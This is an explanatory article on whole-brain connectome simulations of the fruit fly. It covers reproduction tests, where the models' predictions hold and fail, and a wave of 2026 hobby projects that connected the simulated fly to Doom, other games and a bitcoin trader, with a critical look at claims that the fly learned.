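Asis (2026), an independent researcher, tried to reproduce 13 of these results on a newer version of FlyWire in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. This version of the model dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell system. Eight results were reproduced fully, three partly, and two failed. One failure probably happened because the weak connections were missing, which matter when the sugar signal is faint. With the original settings, the model passed four of the five tests Asis ran and narrowly missed the fifth. The 2024 results are therefore reproducible, but a seemingly minor cutoff can change some of them.

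Minnick and colleagues tested the model more strictly. They kept all of Shiu's parameters but replaced the wiring with that of the female brain and nerve cord mapped by Bates and colleagues, a network of 172,433 units. They then chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour is known and set the criteria for success in advance. To pass, a pathway had to meet those criteria and also stop working when they shuffled the neurons' partners, and seven of the 15 did.

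Sugar made MN9 fire in this fly too, and bitter suppressed it, but the response to sugar was weak. When the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second. At 100 it was silent, although Shiu and colleagues had tuned $W$ to give 80% of the maximum at that rate. Water alone had no effect on MN9, though it drives MN9 in the original model and makes thirsty flies extend the proboscis. A value of $W$ that suits one connectome may not suit another, perhaps because each project detects a different share of the synapses, so using the original 0.275 mV in a simulation of the male fly is a guess. *From perception to valence*, a study of sweet taste that reused Shiu's model, adjusted $W$ to control how far activity spread.

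Whether a pathway could drive its target neuron depended largely on its share of that neuron's input. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses could drive it at some level of stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03% or less could not. For example, visual neurons called LPLC2, which detect approaching objects, supply 6.5% of the input to the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off. Stimulating LPLC2 neurons made the giant fibre fire about 45 times a second.

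The simulation failed at the next step of the escape. In a real fly, the giant fibre excites the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through electrical synapses, which the connectome lacks, and the few chemical synapses between them were too weak to activate the motor neuron in the model. Minnick and colleagues got the pathway working by adding a connection by hand, equivalent to 104 synapses on each side. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* reports simulations followed by an experiment on the same escape route in living flies, which tested neurons that synapse onto the output fibres of other neurons. When the researchers stimulated the giant fibres electrically at just below the necessary strength, the jump and flight muscles responded about 20% of the time. Activating the neurons being tested with light raised that to nearly 100%.

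The model had a different weakness in steering. A neuron called DNa02 turns a walking fly towards the neuron's own side by shortening the strides of the legs there. In the silent model, DNa02 could only add activity to the legs on its side. This met the criterion Minnick and colleagues had set, so it is one of the seven passes, but in a simulated body it turned the fly the wrong way. When they gave every neuron random background input, DNa02 began to lower the activity on its own side, as it should, but the effect fell just short of their threshold.

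### Training the unknown numbers

Treating all neurons as identical spiking cells is a poor assumption for vision, because many of the neurons just behind the eye do not spike. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the wiring and used a learning algorithm to find the values that the wiring diagram doesn't specify.

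They pieced together the connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways from several partial maps, then repeated the pattern across the central field of view. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a time constant, and each pair of connected types shared one value for synapse strength. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million for a network without a connectome.

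The algorithm adjusted these numbers until the network could estimate the motion in short video clips. A small decoding network read the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with an earlier one, which the decoder could not do from that input alone, so the simulated fly circuit had to make the comparison. The training used no recordings from real flies.

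Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction across the group of models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. At least one prediction was clearly wrong, because simulated Tm4 cells responded to flashes of light in the opposite way from real ones.

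Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. Models with the right wiring but random parameters still predicted the neurons' light and dark preferences correctly, but did poorly on direction. Models trained on the task with only a rough outline of the wiring predicted neural activity badly.

Wiring and training together did not always determine which motion a neuron would prefer. The neuron T4c prefers upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 trained models, T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and no direction in a third. The upward group was only slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 and 5.357 for the others. Recording from one real neuron would have identified the correct group much more convincingly. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* similarly shows in theory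 that, with a known connectome, recordings from a few neurons are enough to infer the activity of the rest well above chance, and that the inference fails without the connectome.

A broader check of what wiring can predict about vision had mixed results. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded the visual responses of 91 cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were good for orientation, the tilt of a line or edge that excites a neuron, but surprisingly poor for the size of the area each neuron responds to. A few strong connections also had a disproportionate influence on what a neuron did. Clandinin told The Transmitter that connectome simulations may give a "sketch" of what a brain area does, like a pointillist painting that dissolves into dots up close, and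 complained that "some of the papers have tried to stare at every dot".

### A walking rhythm from random numbers

Neither of the 2024 models included the nerve cord. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated part of it in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), using an earlier map of a male fly's cord. They were looking for a central pattern generator, a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm. Biologists had long assumed that walking depends on one, but they had not identified the walking circuit in any animal.

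Pugliese and colleagues simulated a network of 4,604 neurons connected with the front legs. Each neuron had a firing rate instead of individual spikes, and the rate rose once the input exceeded a threshold and levelled off at a maximum. They drew four properties for each neuron at random from plausible ranges, instead of borrowing one set of values for all neurons or training them. They then ran the simulation and repeated the process with new random values, up to 1,024 times. A result that appears in nearly every run is unlikely to depend on the exact values.

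They gave a steady input to each of 933 neurons that carry commands from the brain, one at a time. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNg100, which other researchers had already shown to make flies walk, was among the best. The rhythm persisted with random errors of up to 10% in the synapse counts, which is about the uncertainty in the map.

To find the source of the rhythm, the group removed neurons from the network one at a time, keeping each removal only if the rhythm continued. In 62% of attempts, they ended up with the same three neurons. The first excites the second, the second excites the third, and the third inhibits the other two after a short lag. The third then stops firing for lack of input, and the cycle starts again.

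Two predictions could be tested immediately in headless flies. In the simulation, stimulating DNg100 harder sped up the rhythm, and in the headless flies, brighter light on DNg100 produced faster steps. The simulation also predicted that stimulating DNb08, a type of neuron whose function nobody had studied, would move the legs rhythmically. It did, but the flies waved their legs as if searching for a foothold and did not walk. Researchers still need flies with the right genetic modifications to test the prediction that silencing either of the two excitatory neurons would abolish the rhythm.

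The simulated legs did not walk properly. The left and right sides had no consistent timing between them, the usual insect gait of three legs at a time did not appear, and some important leg muscles received no rhythmic signal. Pugliese and colleagues acknowledge that "rhythmic activity" is quite a permissive standard.

An independent study has since added to the evidence that the cord's wiring can produce a leg rhythm. That evidence is now fairly good, but it is less certain which neurons produce the rhythm. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute traced connections from neurons that make headless flies walk and stop, and found a circuit of five neurons. Only one of the five belongs to the three-neuron circuit, though two belong to a larger circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08.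 Bidaye's circuit also connects to neurons that inhibit its counterpart on the other side of the body, which could explain how left and right legs alternate. The group's experiments, in *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, indicate that each leg has its own rhythm generator, while commands from the brain and feedback from the legs shape the steps.

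### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

Smell is the clearest failure so far. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons of the mushroom body that encode smells, and different odours activate different ones. In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, either of two unrelated odours activated 68% of them, mostly the same ones, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The main cause was excitatory neurons at an earlier stage of the smell system, which in flies act partly through electrical synapses. Reducing their output to 15% of the value in the connectome cut the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6%. Asis had the same problem in FlyWire, which is why 44 neurons in that model have reversed signs. This left too few Kenyon cells active, so Asis also multiplied the strength of their inputs by eight.

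Asis made the model learn by adding a rule that dopamine weakens the synapses of active Kenyon cells, and delivered the "punishment" by stimulating dopamine neurons directly. After 30 trials, the response of the neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second for the punished odour and hardly changed for another odour. The connectome determined which odour the simulated brain learned to avoid, but only with the added rule, the punishment signal and the eightfold boost. With a sixfold boost, the effect was about half as large.

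The models have best predicted proboscis extension, antennal grooming, motion detection and, more roughly, rhythmic leg movement. In taste, grooming and the first stage of escape, researchers knew which neurons to stimulate, strong connections led to the target, and the question was usually whether a neuron would fire. Motion detection also required training the model. The models do badly when a circuit depends on background activity, electrical synapses, neuropeptides or memory, and nobody has shown that they can coordinate a whole animal's movements as a living fly does. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

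Several of these weaknesses would affect a simulation playing *Doom*. The game's images would have to enter through a visual system in which many neurons do not spike, and steering would depend on neurons like DNa02, which need background activity to turn a fly the right way. A player also has to keep responding sensibly for minutes as the scene changes, whereas Shiu and colleagues ran their simulations for one second at a time.

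## How the Doom program connects the game to the simulated neurons

Wormuth, who works at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase according to Slashdot, named his program Doomfly. He explained on X that frames go in, key presses come out, and PPL101 gets a pulse when the player takes damage. He also made the code open source and set up a page where anyone could watch the training live, according to TechSpot.

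More of the technical detail comes from *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), another hobbyist's documentation for a project that connected the same simulated nervous system to a webcam and a small walking machine. It explains what the machine borrowed from Doomfly and how the two differ. Both run all 166,700 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire cells, with the values that Shiu and colleagues chose for a female fly's brain. Both also have 25.6 million connections, the total for the male map with no cutoff for weak connections. Doomfly therefore seems to keep even the connections of one or two synapses, many of which may be false.

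### From the screen to the eye

Each frame becomes 3,335 brightness values and 811 colour values, according to Pixel Magazine's *Mapearam o cérebro de uma mosca. Alguém o pôs a jogar Doom* (2026). The builder of the walking machine found exactly 3,335 photoreceptors of types R1 to R6 in the map, so each brightness value almost certainly goes to one of these cells, which flies use mainly to detect brightness and motion. The colour values go to R8 cells, which respond to blue or green light in a living fly. Many of the dangers and corpses in *Doom* are red, which flies can barely see, so a developer must either drop the red or represent it as something else.

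The simulated eyes are missing many photoreceptors. Each facet of a fly's eye has six R1–R6 cells and one R8 cell behind it, and the map has columns for about 1,780 facets across both eyes. Intact eyes would therefore have about 10,700 R1–R6 cells and 1,780 R8 cells. Doomfly uses less than a third as many R1–R6 cells and less than half as many R8 cells, probably because so many photoreceptors lay at the damaged edge of the specimen.

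The picture also loses most of its detail when the program converts it to brightness inputs. The original game draws 64,000 pixels (320 by 200). If the program spreads them evenly over the inputs, each input covers about 19 pixels, so a distant monster only a few pixels wide would barely change any input.

### Where the picture stops

A fly's photoreceptors release histamine in amounts that rise and fall with the light, without firing spikes. Histamine inhibits the cells of the lamina, the first layer of the visual system. That inhibition has no effect in a model whose neurons start out silent.

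Doomfly adds a constant 12 mV input to the lamina, which is probably meant to solve this problem. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a steady pull towards 12 mV makes a cell fire over and over. With the standard values, the voltage takes 17.5 ms to reach the threshold, and the cell then rests for 2.2 ms:

$$20 \ln\!\left(\frac{12}{12-7}\right) + 2.2 \approx 19.7 \text{ ms}$$

That is about 50 spikes a second. Light can now lower the rate and darkness can restore it, so the lamina can pass on changes in brightness.

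The next layer, the medulla, doesn't pass the visual signal on. In the tests that *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes, the lamina responded correctly to images, but the neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the camera image. The builder attributes this to the spiking model, since the medulla cells involved do not spike in a real fly, and to a group of inhibitory cells that suppress them. Doomfly had the same problem. The builder cites a note from that project saying that its "biological readouts" stayed silent under visual input. The two programs share their wiring and neuron values, so their results aren't fully independent, but they fit the general weakness of spiking models in the early visual system.

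The walking machine bypasses the medulla. Ordinary image-processing software measures how the picture moves and expands, then directly stimulates the fly's motion-detecting cells and its detectors for approaching objects. Activity then reaches the neurons that command movement. An expanding image made the giant fibre, the escape neuron, fire 132 times a second. Stimulating the cells for front-to-back motion in both eyes, the pattern a fly sees when it moves forward, made the left steering neuron, DNa02, fire 26 times a second and the right one only twice, although both eyes received the same kind of signal. With this method, conventional software does most of the visual processing, while Doomfly leaves more of it to the fly's own wiring, which doesn't work at the medulla.

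The builder found another fault deeper in the brain. About 410 cells in the smell system and mushroom body excite one another, and any stimulus above roughly 7 mV sets them firing 400 times a second, close to the maximum that the refractory period allows. They never stop, because model neurons of this kind don't fatigue. Their activity keeps the whole network firing at about 12 spikes a second per neuron. If Doomfly's network behaves the same way, a live display will show constant activity even when the player is facing a blank wall.

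### The timing

*Doom* updates its world 35 times a second, or once every 28.6 ms. The neuron equations need much finer steps, because a spike takes effect after only 1.8 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, the number needed for each game update is

$$\frac{1/35 \text{ s}}{0.0001 \text{ s}} \approx 286$$

The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses the walking machine's 0.1 ms step. Doomfly may well use the same step, since the walking machine's builder credits Doomfly for the schedule on which the neurons run.

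At 286 steps per update, the program calculates nearly 48 million neuron states before the game moves on, or 1.7 billion for each second of play. On the builder's ordinary processor, 20 ms of fly time took about 85 ms to compute. At that speed, *Doom* would run at about eight updates a second instead of 35. A graphics card took only 14 ms, which is fast enough to keep up. Slow hardware doesn't have to put the fly at a disadvantage, though, because a program can pause the game until the network has finished. The player then behaves exactly as it would at full speed, but the game looks slower to anyone watching.

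A visual signal crosses at least five synapses between a photoreceptor and an output neuron, which carries commands out of the brain. Each synapse adds a delay of 1.8 ms, plus up to 9 ms for the next neuron's voltage to rise. With five synapses, the simulated fly would react 9 to 54 ms after the frame, or up to two updates late. People take around 200 ms, so the fly would react faster than a person if the signal reached the output neuron.

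### From spikes to key presses

Some of *Doom*'s controls have obvious counterparts in a fly. Among the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, DNp09 makes a fly walk forward, MDN makes it walk backward, and the two DNa02 neurons steer. A simple output mapping could count the spikes of both DNa02 neurons and turn the player towards the side with more spikes. Firing a gun has no such counterpart, so the developer has to choose a neuron for it arbitrarily.

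Counting spikes is difficult at 35 updates a second. At the rates from the walking machine, 26 spikes a second on the left and 2 on the right, the left neuron fires 0.74 times per update on average and the right one 0.06 times, so on many updates neither fires. Over ten updates the counts come to about seven and one, which is enough to tell the two sides apart, but collecting them takes nearly 0.3 seconds. A usable mapping therefore has to average over time or pool many neurons. The developer chooses how much to average, and this can make the same brain look twitchy or deliberate.

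Wormuth's post mentions a mapping from activity to controls but doesn't give the rule. Pixel Magazine reports that shooting, turning and walking all come from the network's dynamics. That may be right, but the silent readouts count against the idea that the fly sees a monster and shoots. Unless Wormuth later got the visual signal through, the activity behind the key presses probably had little to do with the picture. It could have come from background firing, or from neurons close to the eye that have no role in movement. The code that chooses the keys is therefore the most informative part of the program.

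Whether the picture gets past the medulla also affects whether Doomfly has a closed loop. The builder of the walking machine writes that Doomfly lacks a "return arrow", apparently meaning that the simulated fly gets no sense of its own body's movement. A game can provide feedback without one, because turning left changes the next frame. But if the picture stops in the medulla, the player's actions change what the photoreceptors receive without changing what the brain does next. The damage signal would then be the only signal from the game to reach the central brain. Mineault calls a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome "a research-grade problem".

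### What PPL101 does in a living fly

The damage signal has the strongest biological basis of any part of the program. PPL101 belongs to a cluster of dopamine neurons whose output fibres end in the mushroom body. An electric shock makes these neurons fire. If researchers activate PPL101 with light instead of a shock while a fly smells an odour, the fly later avoids that odour.

Each odour activates a small set of Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that promote either approach or avoidance. PPL101 releases dopamine where the Kenyon cells meet an output neuron that promotes approach. An enzyme inside each Kenyon cell responds most strongly when dopamine coincides with calcium from the cell's own recent spikes, and this response weakens the synapse. The synapses of Kenyon cells that were silent don't change. The next time the fly meets the punished odour, the approach neuron gets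 less input, so the fly is more likely to avoid that odour, while its attraction to other odours stays the same.

Wormuth used the PPL101 neurons for punishment, but Pixel Magazine associates them with hunger and aggression. The link with hunger has some basis, since these neurons suppress food-seeking memories in well-fed flies.

A common way to write the learning rule is

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, x \, D \, w$$

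where $w$ is the strength of the connection from a Kenyon cell to the output neuron, $x$ is how active the Kenyon cell has recently been, $D$ is the amount of dopamine, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If either $x$ or $D$ is zero, nothing changes.

For example, a connection of ten synapses at 0.275 mV each has a strength of 2.75 mV. Let $\eta$ be 0.05, $x$ be 0.8 and $D$ be 1 (all three values are invented). One punishment changes the strength by −0.05 × 0.8 × 1 × 2.75 = −0.11 mV, which leaves it at 2.64 mV. Thirty punishments reduce it to 0.81 mV.

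The rate at which recent activity fades matters in a shooter because damage can come seconds after its cause appears. If $x$ decays with a time constant of one second and a monster comes into view two seconds before its fireball lands, the activity from that first sight will have only 14% of its original $x$ left at the moment of damage, while activity from just before the impact is punished at nearly full strength. The rule also needs a way for synapses to recover, because 200 punishments at the rate above leave less than a thousandth of the original strength, and a long run of *Doom* has many more than 200 hits.

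### Why the pulse alone teaches nothing

The equations of Shiu and colleagues contain no such rule, so with them alone a pulse to PPL101 is only a burst of ordinary excitation. Its direct effect on a neuron's voltage shrinks to less than 1% within about 100 ms, or three to four game updates, and repeated pulses leave the connections unchanged.

If the pulse is strong enough to set off the self-exciting loop in the mushroom body, the network stays more active from then on, even though no synapse has changed. This happens regardless of what the player was doing when the damage came, so the increased activity carries no information about what to avoid.

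Any developer of a fly simulation has to choose whether connections can change, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Asis had to add a rule for weakening synapses to a simulated fly that learned to avoid an odour. Another hobby program, *fly-brain*, handles learning in a separate file from the neuron model. That file changes the connections between 4,133 Kenyon cells and 96 output neurons, and the program labels 307 dopamine neurons as "reward" and 24 as "punishment".

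Wormuth's post, which Gizmodo reproduced, calls the PPL101 stimulus "reinforcement" but includes no rule for changing synapses. The code can settle the matter in a simple way: if the program writes to the table of connection strengths after damage, the network can learn, and if it only ever reads from the table, it can't. (A learning rule could also act on the output mapping. In that case the software around the fly would be learning and the fly's brain would not.)

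Even a good learning rule would work only if it changed the right synapses. Most Kenyon cells respond to smells, which *Doom* doesn't have, and only a small minority receive visual signals. If the picture never gets past the medulla, the activity of those cells cannot depend on whether a corridor contains a monster. Dopamine would then weaken the synapses of whichever Kenyon cells happened to be firing, and if the mushroom body is stuck in its self-exciting state, those would be mostly the same cells every time.

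The choice of signal is also a problem. Pixel Magazine specifies that *non-fatal* damage triggers PPL101, so the hit that kills the player apparently goes unpunished. Wormuth mentions no reward for killing a monster or finishing a level. A fly that learned perfectly from this signal might find a safe place and stay there. Few people would call that playing *Doom*, although it would count as learning to survive, which is what Wormuth asked about.

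### Whether the fly improved

Bentley (2026) gives the best description of the fly's play in the PC Gamer article *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly*. Bentley found the fly on round 6385 and was unimpressed. Wormuth's post appeared on 6 September and Bentley's article on the morning of the 10th. If the count started no earlier than the post and the program played one game at a time, rounds lasted at most about a minute on average. This is weak evidence of skill, because a round may end for reasons other than death, and no evidence of improvement, which would require comparing early rounds with late ones. The press coverage gives no survival times for that comparison, and TechSpot left the outcome open. Slashdot's headline, *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom*, was premature.

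The run was long enough to show whether the fly's play improved, provided the program saved the length of each round. If rounds last 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about the same, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement requires comparing roughly the first 1,600 rounds with the last 1,600. The fly had played nearly twice that total of 3,200 when Bentley looked in. Wormuth would also need to have left the program unchanged during the run, because adjusting the controls partway through could improve the score without the fly learning anything.

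A rising curve would not show what caused the improvement. To find out, someone would have to run several versions of the program from the same starting point, on the same level and difficulty.

| Version | What the program does differently | Survival if the fly learns from damage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | Rises over the rounds |
| Dopamine off | Never stimulates PPL101 | Stays flat |
| Dopamine at the wrong time | Gives as many pulses, at random moments | Stays flat or rises less |
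| Frozen synapses | Gives pulses as usual but keeps every connection fixed | Stays flat |
| Random keys | Presses each key as often as before, at random moments | Stays flat, at the level luck achieves |

The mistimed pulses are probably the most useful control, because stimulating PPL101 adds activity to the network, which might make the player move more and so get hit less without any learning. *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions* (Claridge-Chang, 2024) reports that activating dopamine neurons involved in smell memory also immediately attracts or repels living flies, by a route separate from learning. A *Doom* fly that dodged right after every hit could be showing a similar immediate reaction, in which case it would dodge no better in round 6,000 than in round 1.

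If the normal version did beat all the others, the simulated fly would have learned something from being shot. Testing whether it needed a fly's wiring to do so would require a separate comparison with a scrambled network.

### The other *Doom* fly

On 7 September, a day after Wormuth's post, Andrei Apanasik posted a clip from another *Doom* project with the words "But can it run DOOM?!" and the reply "Well...actually, yes." Ferreira's article links to this clip rather than Wormuth's as its example of the fly playing *Doom*, and has an image by Apanasik at the top.

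Apanasik's post does not explain how game data reached the neurons, what the neurons controlled, or whether the program had a punishment signal. The 3,335 brightness inputs, the lamina current and the PPL101 pulses belong to Doomfly, and there is no reason to assume Apanasik's version shares them. The post repeats the old joke about getting *Doom* to run on unlikely hardware. Unlike Wormuth, Apanasik didn't suggest in the post that the fly would get better at the game.

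## The other games and stunts, and how the attention spread

*Doom* was one of more than a dozen tasks that people gave the simulated fly in the first half of September 2026. The results look similar on video, but the programs differ mainly in which part learns, if any. That largely determines how much of the performance could come from the fly's wiring.

| Game or task | Maker and date | What goes in | What comes out | What learns |
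|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Minecraft* | Evan Sinclair Smith, 4 September | Events in the game | A fly's movements | Apparently nothing |
| *Super Mario 64* | Jessica Paquette, 7 September | The game's picture | Mario's controls | Apparently nothing |
| *Beat Saber* | lyra bubbles, about 8 September | The game's picture, which has little effect | Swings of two swords | The program, on one music track |
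| Bitcoin trading | Alex Wormuth, 10 September | A picture of a price chart | Buy, sell or hold | Synapses, through reward and punishment signals |

Others had the fly park a car, cut doner kebab, write LinkedIn posts, solve a Rubik's cube and fight the computer players in *Super Smash Bros.*

### Programs in which nothing learns

Smith's fly hovers, turns and tumbles in a room made of glass blocks. Press accounts differ on how much of this its neurons control. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese report from 6 September, attributed every turn directly to neural activity, not to a game script. Ten days later, 虎嗅网's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) described a less direct link, in which events in the game stimulate the network and its activity then influences whether the fly flies, grooms, looks for food or flees. If the second account is right, the neurons help to choose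 an action and ordinary software animates it.

Smith had not released the code when the earlier report came out, so that report's claim about the script rested on a video and a short post. In 虎嗅网, Smith denied uploading a fly's brain and said that people had designed the rules for the neurons' activity and the way the network interacts with the game.

Paquette's video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls, according to Gizmodo. *Fly Rig Anatomy*, by the builder of the walking machine, discusses a program called Fly64 that is apparently Paquette's. Fly64 feeds the picture in at or near the photoreceptors, then adds a constant drive and random noise to every neuron. The paper groups Fly64 with Doomfly among the programs that still get silent or weak responses further along.

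The added drive and noise bypass the medulla, where the picture gets lost, and directly reach the neurons behind Mario's controls, so Mario could jump about with the screen switched off. Bumping into walls is also to be expected if the player can't see them.

### Training the software that reads the neurons

Some of the demonstrations Mineault examined train a flexible controller on top of the connectome. *FlyJack*, a fly that plays blackjack, shows how such a controller works because its maker lists which parts are real and which are not.

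The program uses the 138,639 neurons of a FlyWire simulation. Its maker chose smell as the input because visual signals did not reach the central brain in this model either. One type of smell neuron fires between 20 and 150 times a second depending on the player's total, another does the same for the dealer's card, and a third fires at 150 if the player has an ace that can count as 11. A linear readout, a weighted sum of neural activity, then produces one score for taking another card and one for stopping. Training could change only the weights in that sum. The fly's synapses never change, its leg gestures are scripted animations, and each decision replays one of five simulation runs that the maker computed in advance.

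This form of blackjack has only about 200 situations in which the choice is not obvious, given by the combinations of ten player totals (12 to 21), ten dealer cards, and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The input already identifies the situation, so the simulated brain only has to produce different patterns of activity for different situations, as many other networks could. The readout learns what to do in each. *FlyJack* openly lists what each part does, and a similar list for each of the other demonstrations would have prevented a good deal of confusion.

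*Beat Saber* is a rhythm game in which the player slashes coloured blocks in time with music. Mineault noticed the simulated fly that played it when he came back from a holiday. He says its maker mentioned that the fly is overtrained on one track, doesn't generalise to others, and hardly uses the visual input. A track presents the same blocks at the same moments every time, so a program can learn when to swing without learning to see the blocks.

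The maker, who posts as lyra bubbles, told readers that training was still under way and that the vision and controls needed work, 虎嗅网 reported. She also insisted that the connectome model generates the movements and that they are not a recording. Both statements can be true, but a network that has memorised one track performs much as a recording would, and viewers can't tell the two apart from the video. Playing the fly an unfamiliar track would reveal the difference, and by the maker's account the fly fails that test.

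### Changing the fly's connections

Mineault found that other projects train through the connectome itself using backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection slightly to reduce it. Mineault thinks the results are "cool" but that the connectome is beside the point in these projects too.

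If all 25.6 million connections in the male map are free to change, training can overwrite the synapse counts that researchers spent years measuring, leaving only the pattern of which neurons connect to which. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted only 734 numbers and checked the result against recordings from real flies, a check that a high score in a video game can't replace.

Wormuth's bitcoin trader, Stonkfly, uses a method closer to what happens in an insect. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer turns simulated fly brain into a crypto day trader* (2026) gives the details. The program draws a 320-by-180-pixel price chart, divides it between the fly's two eyes with some overlap in the middle, and feeds the colours to the simulated photoreceptors. The fly never receives the prices as numbers. The program stimulates 15 reward cells when the portfolio gains value and two aversive cells, possibly the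 PPL101 pair again, when it loses value. Wormuth's description mentions changes in synapses, and the live page, *STONKFLY*, has a counter labelled "memory changed", so this program does seem to include a learning rule.

It is doubtful that the rule can teach the fly anything useful. If the fly holds bitcoin and the price rises, it gets a reward whatever it last decided. Trading fees count as losses, which discourages trading. Wormuth gave the fly $100, and the program allows up to 24 orders a day of up to $10 each, or $240 in total. With an invented fee of 0.5%, trading that much costs $1.20 a day, more than 1% of the starting money. In a flat market, a perfect learner might learn to do nothing. The chart also has to get through the same visual system that stops the picture in Doomfly, and if it doesn't, the fly can't use it to trade.

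The fly makes a decision every half second, or 172,800 a day, but the software around it lets at most 24 of those become orders. The software also forbids borrowing to trade and betting on falling prices. A small loss would therefore not be evidence that the fly is prudent.

### Two experiments on the fly itself

Nico Christie, an entrepreneur and AI researcher, told Ferreira that he found the trend funny but wanted to make "the science behind it more rigorous". His first attempt became famous as the "bisexual" fly. On 10 September he posted that he had blocked the output of mAL, a group of neurons that inhibit P1 neurons in males. He then gave the model cues from other males and counted spikes in eight candidate P1 neurons. *We Hijacked a Fruit Fly’s Brain and Made It Write VICE Headlines* (Kharas, 2026) reproduces the result, in which the count rose from 0 to between 1 and 5 in three experiments.

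Nothing in this experiment learns, and its design is closer to the tests by Shiu and colleagues than to the games. Christie tested whether the wiring would reproduce an effect from a 2015 study of living flies. It did, in the expected direction, but the effect was small, only a handful of spikes. The data don't fully support the label, because P1 neurons promote aggression as well as courtship, and the same spikes could occur in a male preparing to court another male or to fight him.

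Christie made a second, more ambitious claim with Peter Wang. On 14 September, Wang posted that the two had run the connectome and found a group of neurons (types hΔA, hΔG, hΔH and hΔI) that "could allow the fly to navigate using fast synaptic weight updates". These neurons belong to the central complex, a region flies use for navigation. It also contains the fly's compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns.

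A brain can hold a recent fact, such as the direction of food, in two ways. Some neurons can keep firing for as long as the fact matters, as in the compass, or some synapses can briefly change strength and store the fact while the neurons are quiet. Wang claims that these four cell types could work in the second way. He called this "fast-weight continual learning in a fly" and added that current large language models don't do it.

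The post names the cells but gives no measurements, such as how well the simulated fly finds its way with and without the fast changes. MaleCNS contains no rule for how synapses change, so Christie and Wang must have supplied one. A successful simulation would therefore show only that the wiring is compatible with their rule. The word "could" in the post fits that reading, but establishing that this happens "in a fly" would take recordings from these neurons while a living fly navigates. The remark about language models isn't evidence either way.

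In his article, published the same day, Mineault wrote of experiments with more realistic learning in general that "we may get some real science out of it". Christie and Wang's claim is a better candidate for that than most because it is specific enough to test.

### Why it took days

Hobbyists were simulating fly brains before the *Cell* paper appeared. By August 2026, DenisSergeevitch had posted a program called *desktop-fly* on GitHub, in which a FlyWire simulation drives a 3D fly around a Mac's screen. Publicity followed in September, and Google's X post announcing the map had 16.8 million views by the time Popular AI reproduced it on 18 October.

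Anyone curious could start at once because the connection table fits easily on a laptop, and a programmer can make it much smaller. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a second *Minecraft* project, Fly Brain Minecraft, that packs its version of the connectome into about 23 megabytes. The file comes with the game modification, so players don't have to download anything from Janelia.

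Part of the saving comes from leaving out connections with fewer than five synapses. The remaining 6.3 million connections are about a quarter of the number in Doomfly, but they contain 90 million synapses, most of the map's total. The file also lists 176,422 neurons, nearly 10,000 more than Berg and colleagues count, probably because its maker filtered the loose fragments differently. Two programs advertised as "the full fly brain" can therefore run rather different networks. The equations of Shiu and colleagues were also ready to use.

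Developers did much of this work with AI coding models. Smith built the *Minecraft* fly with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Paquette described the Mario code as "100% vibe coded with GPT Astra". Vibe coding means telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and accepting the code it writes, often without studying it line by line. This let people with no background in neuroscience connect a brain model to a game in days, but a developer may not know exactly what makes the character move. A coding model asked to get Mario moving might well add noise to every neuron, and the developer could sincerely attribute the resulting movement to the fly.

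Running a brain simulation is now within reach of personal projects. 新智元 went further and concluded that whole-brain emulation is coming within reach too. But emulation also requires evidence that the model behaves like the original for the same reasons, and using a coding model to write a game interface doesn't provide that evidence.

### Views, coins and headlines

Smith's post had tens of millions of views by 16 September, according to 虎嗅网. "It's just been amazing how big this has gotten," Smith told Ferreira. Janelia's licence already allowed all of this, and Google encouraged it. On 10 September, Google's AI account, which has 2.4 million followers, posted about the public's response. Mineault, though he criticised the demonstrations, was also pleased that the public was taking an interest in the science. Some commenters felt sorry for the fly.

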